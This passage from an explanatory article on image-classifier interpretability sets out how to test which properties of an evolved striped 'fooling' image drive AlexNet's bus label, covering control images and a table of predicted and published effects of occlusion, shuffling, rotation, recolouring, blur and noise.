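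The results are evidence against the idea that a network needs an object's whole layout to be confident, but they do not clearly support either of the other views. The remaining pixels keep their full colours, so they are not faint values, and they rarely form a part that a person could name. The same procedure, applied to the striped image, would show whether the network needed pixels from many bands to give the bus label or only a compact piece of one edge.

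### Why location is not enough

Suppose every method agrees that the middle of the striped image matters. That still leaves open what about the middle matters. One can split the pixel values in a region into three parts:

$$x_{\text{region}} = m + e + d$$

where m is the region's average colour, e is the visible pattern of stripes around that average, and d is the remaining faint differences between pixels. Imagine three networks that each gain 5 points of bus logit from the region, one because of m, one because of e and one because of d. A grey square removes all three parts, so the logit falls by 5 in each network and the maps are identical.

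Ribeiro and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because every region has the tone. Raw gradients contain more information, including a sign for each colour value, but they describe the effect of small changes, and the maps usually made from them discard the signs and merge the colours.

A better approach is to change one property of the image and keep the others, for example by recolouring the bands without moving their edges. Burgert and colleagues did this for sets of photographs by suppressing shape, texture or colour, and Doshi and colleagues kept the pieces but changed their arrangement. Similar changes to a single image can test what drives its prediction.

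### Altered images and their controls

A drop in the bus logit does not prove that the missing feature mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that scores may fall simply because the network was never trained on anything like the altered image. The fill-in that replaces the feature, such as a grey or noisy patch, can also add evidence for a class, like a small fooling image. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet-50 images made only of it, the network confidently labelled most types of fill-in.

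The striped image already differs from the training photographs, and altering it may increase the difference. Four kinds of control image would help:

- The fill-in alone, to check that it does not raise or lower the bus logit by itself.
- The intact stripes with only the side effects of the change, such as thin lines where shuffled pieces would meet.
- Photographs of buses with the same change, to find out whether it also disrupts the network's response to real buses.
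- Evolved images for other labels with the same change, to find out whether it lowers the logit of any fooling image.

Suppose covering half the stripes with grey lowers the bus logit by 12, while covering an equal area of sky in bus photographs lowers it by 3. Roughly 3 of the 12 points might then come from the grey area itself. This is only an estimate, because sky may provide some evidence for a bus. Repeating the test with a blurred fill would show whether the result depends on the grey.

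### A test plan for the striped image

The plan below uses the earlier illustration of a 256-pixel image divided into eight horizontal bands, each 32 pixels high. The researcher should average the bus logit over the same ten crops that the original search used, and also record the highest logit among the other labels. The three middle columns contain predictions derived from the views, and the last column lists published results, all from other images.

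| Change | Prediction of the overall-pattern view | Prediction of the local-pattern view | Prediction of the small-values view | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover four of the eight bands with grey | Large fall, possibly by more than half | Fall by about half | Fall by about half | Removing repeated elements from evolved images often lowered confidence slightly (Nguyen and colleagues) |
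| Shuffle 51-pixel squares, wider than a band | Large fall | Small fall | Unclear | ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy on photographs after a 3 × 3 shuffle (Burgert and colleagues) |
| Shuffle 16-pixel squares, narrower than a band | Large fall | Small fall if colour or short edges are enough, otherwise large | Unclear | ResNet-50 kept 28% after a 6 × 6 shuffle (Burgert and colleagues) |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | Large fall | Large fall if the network needs horizontal edges, otherwise small | Large fall | Rotating photographs generally changed the output (Zeiler and Fergus) |
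| Recolour yellow as equally bright grey | Small fall if layout matters more than colour | Large fall if the patterns include yellow, otherwise small | Small fall if the faint differences remain | ResNet-50 lost less accuracy on greyscale photographs than after a 6 × 6 shuffle (Burgert and colleagues) |
| Blur by a few pixels | Little change | Small fall | Large fall | ResNet-50 kept 80% after smoothing that preserved strong edges (Burgert and colleagues) |
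| Add faint random noise | Little change | Little change | Little change | Random noise harmed digit networks far less than chosen changes did (Szegedy and colleagues) |
| Add wheels and windows | Larger rise when they are in the right places | Similar rise wherever they are | No consistent change | None |

The size of the shuffled squares matters because 64-pixel squares would all be identical. Squares 51 pixels wide start at different points in the bands, and each contains at least one yellow-black edge. Squares 16 pixels wide are almost entirely yellow or entirely black. Shuffling these smaller squares at random leaves about as much horizontal edge as before (roughly 120 short segments instead of 112), but it breaks up the long lines and adds a similar amount of vertical edge.

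The small-values view does not clearly predict the effect of shuffling, because a convolutional filter responds equally to a faint pattern wherever it occurs. If the faint values raise the logit only in particular places, moving them should lower it, but if they form tiny patterns that raise the logit anywhere, those patterns could remain intact inside the shuffled squares.

Rotation is also a weak test, because a large fall is consistent with all three views. Random noise can't distinguish between the views either, because thousands of random changes mostly cancel out. The noise test is still worth including, because a large fall would mean that the bus label was unusually fragile and that small losses in the other rows were hard to interpret.

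Adding wheels and windows is the best way to tell whether AlexNet is responding to an overall pattern or to local ones. The researcher should paste them in once with the wheels below the bands and the windows above, as on a bus, and once with the positions swapped, covering the same area of stripe each time. If the bus logit rises equally both times, stays high after the 51-pixel shuffle and a light blur, and drops sharply when the yellow is turned grey, AlexNet is responding mainly to local patterns that include colour.
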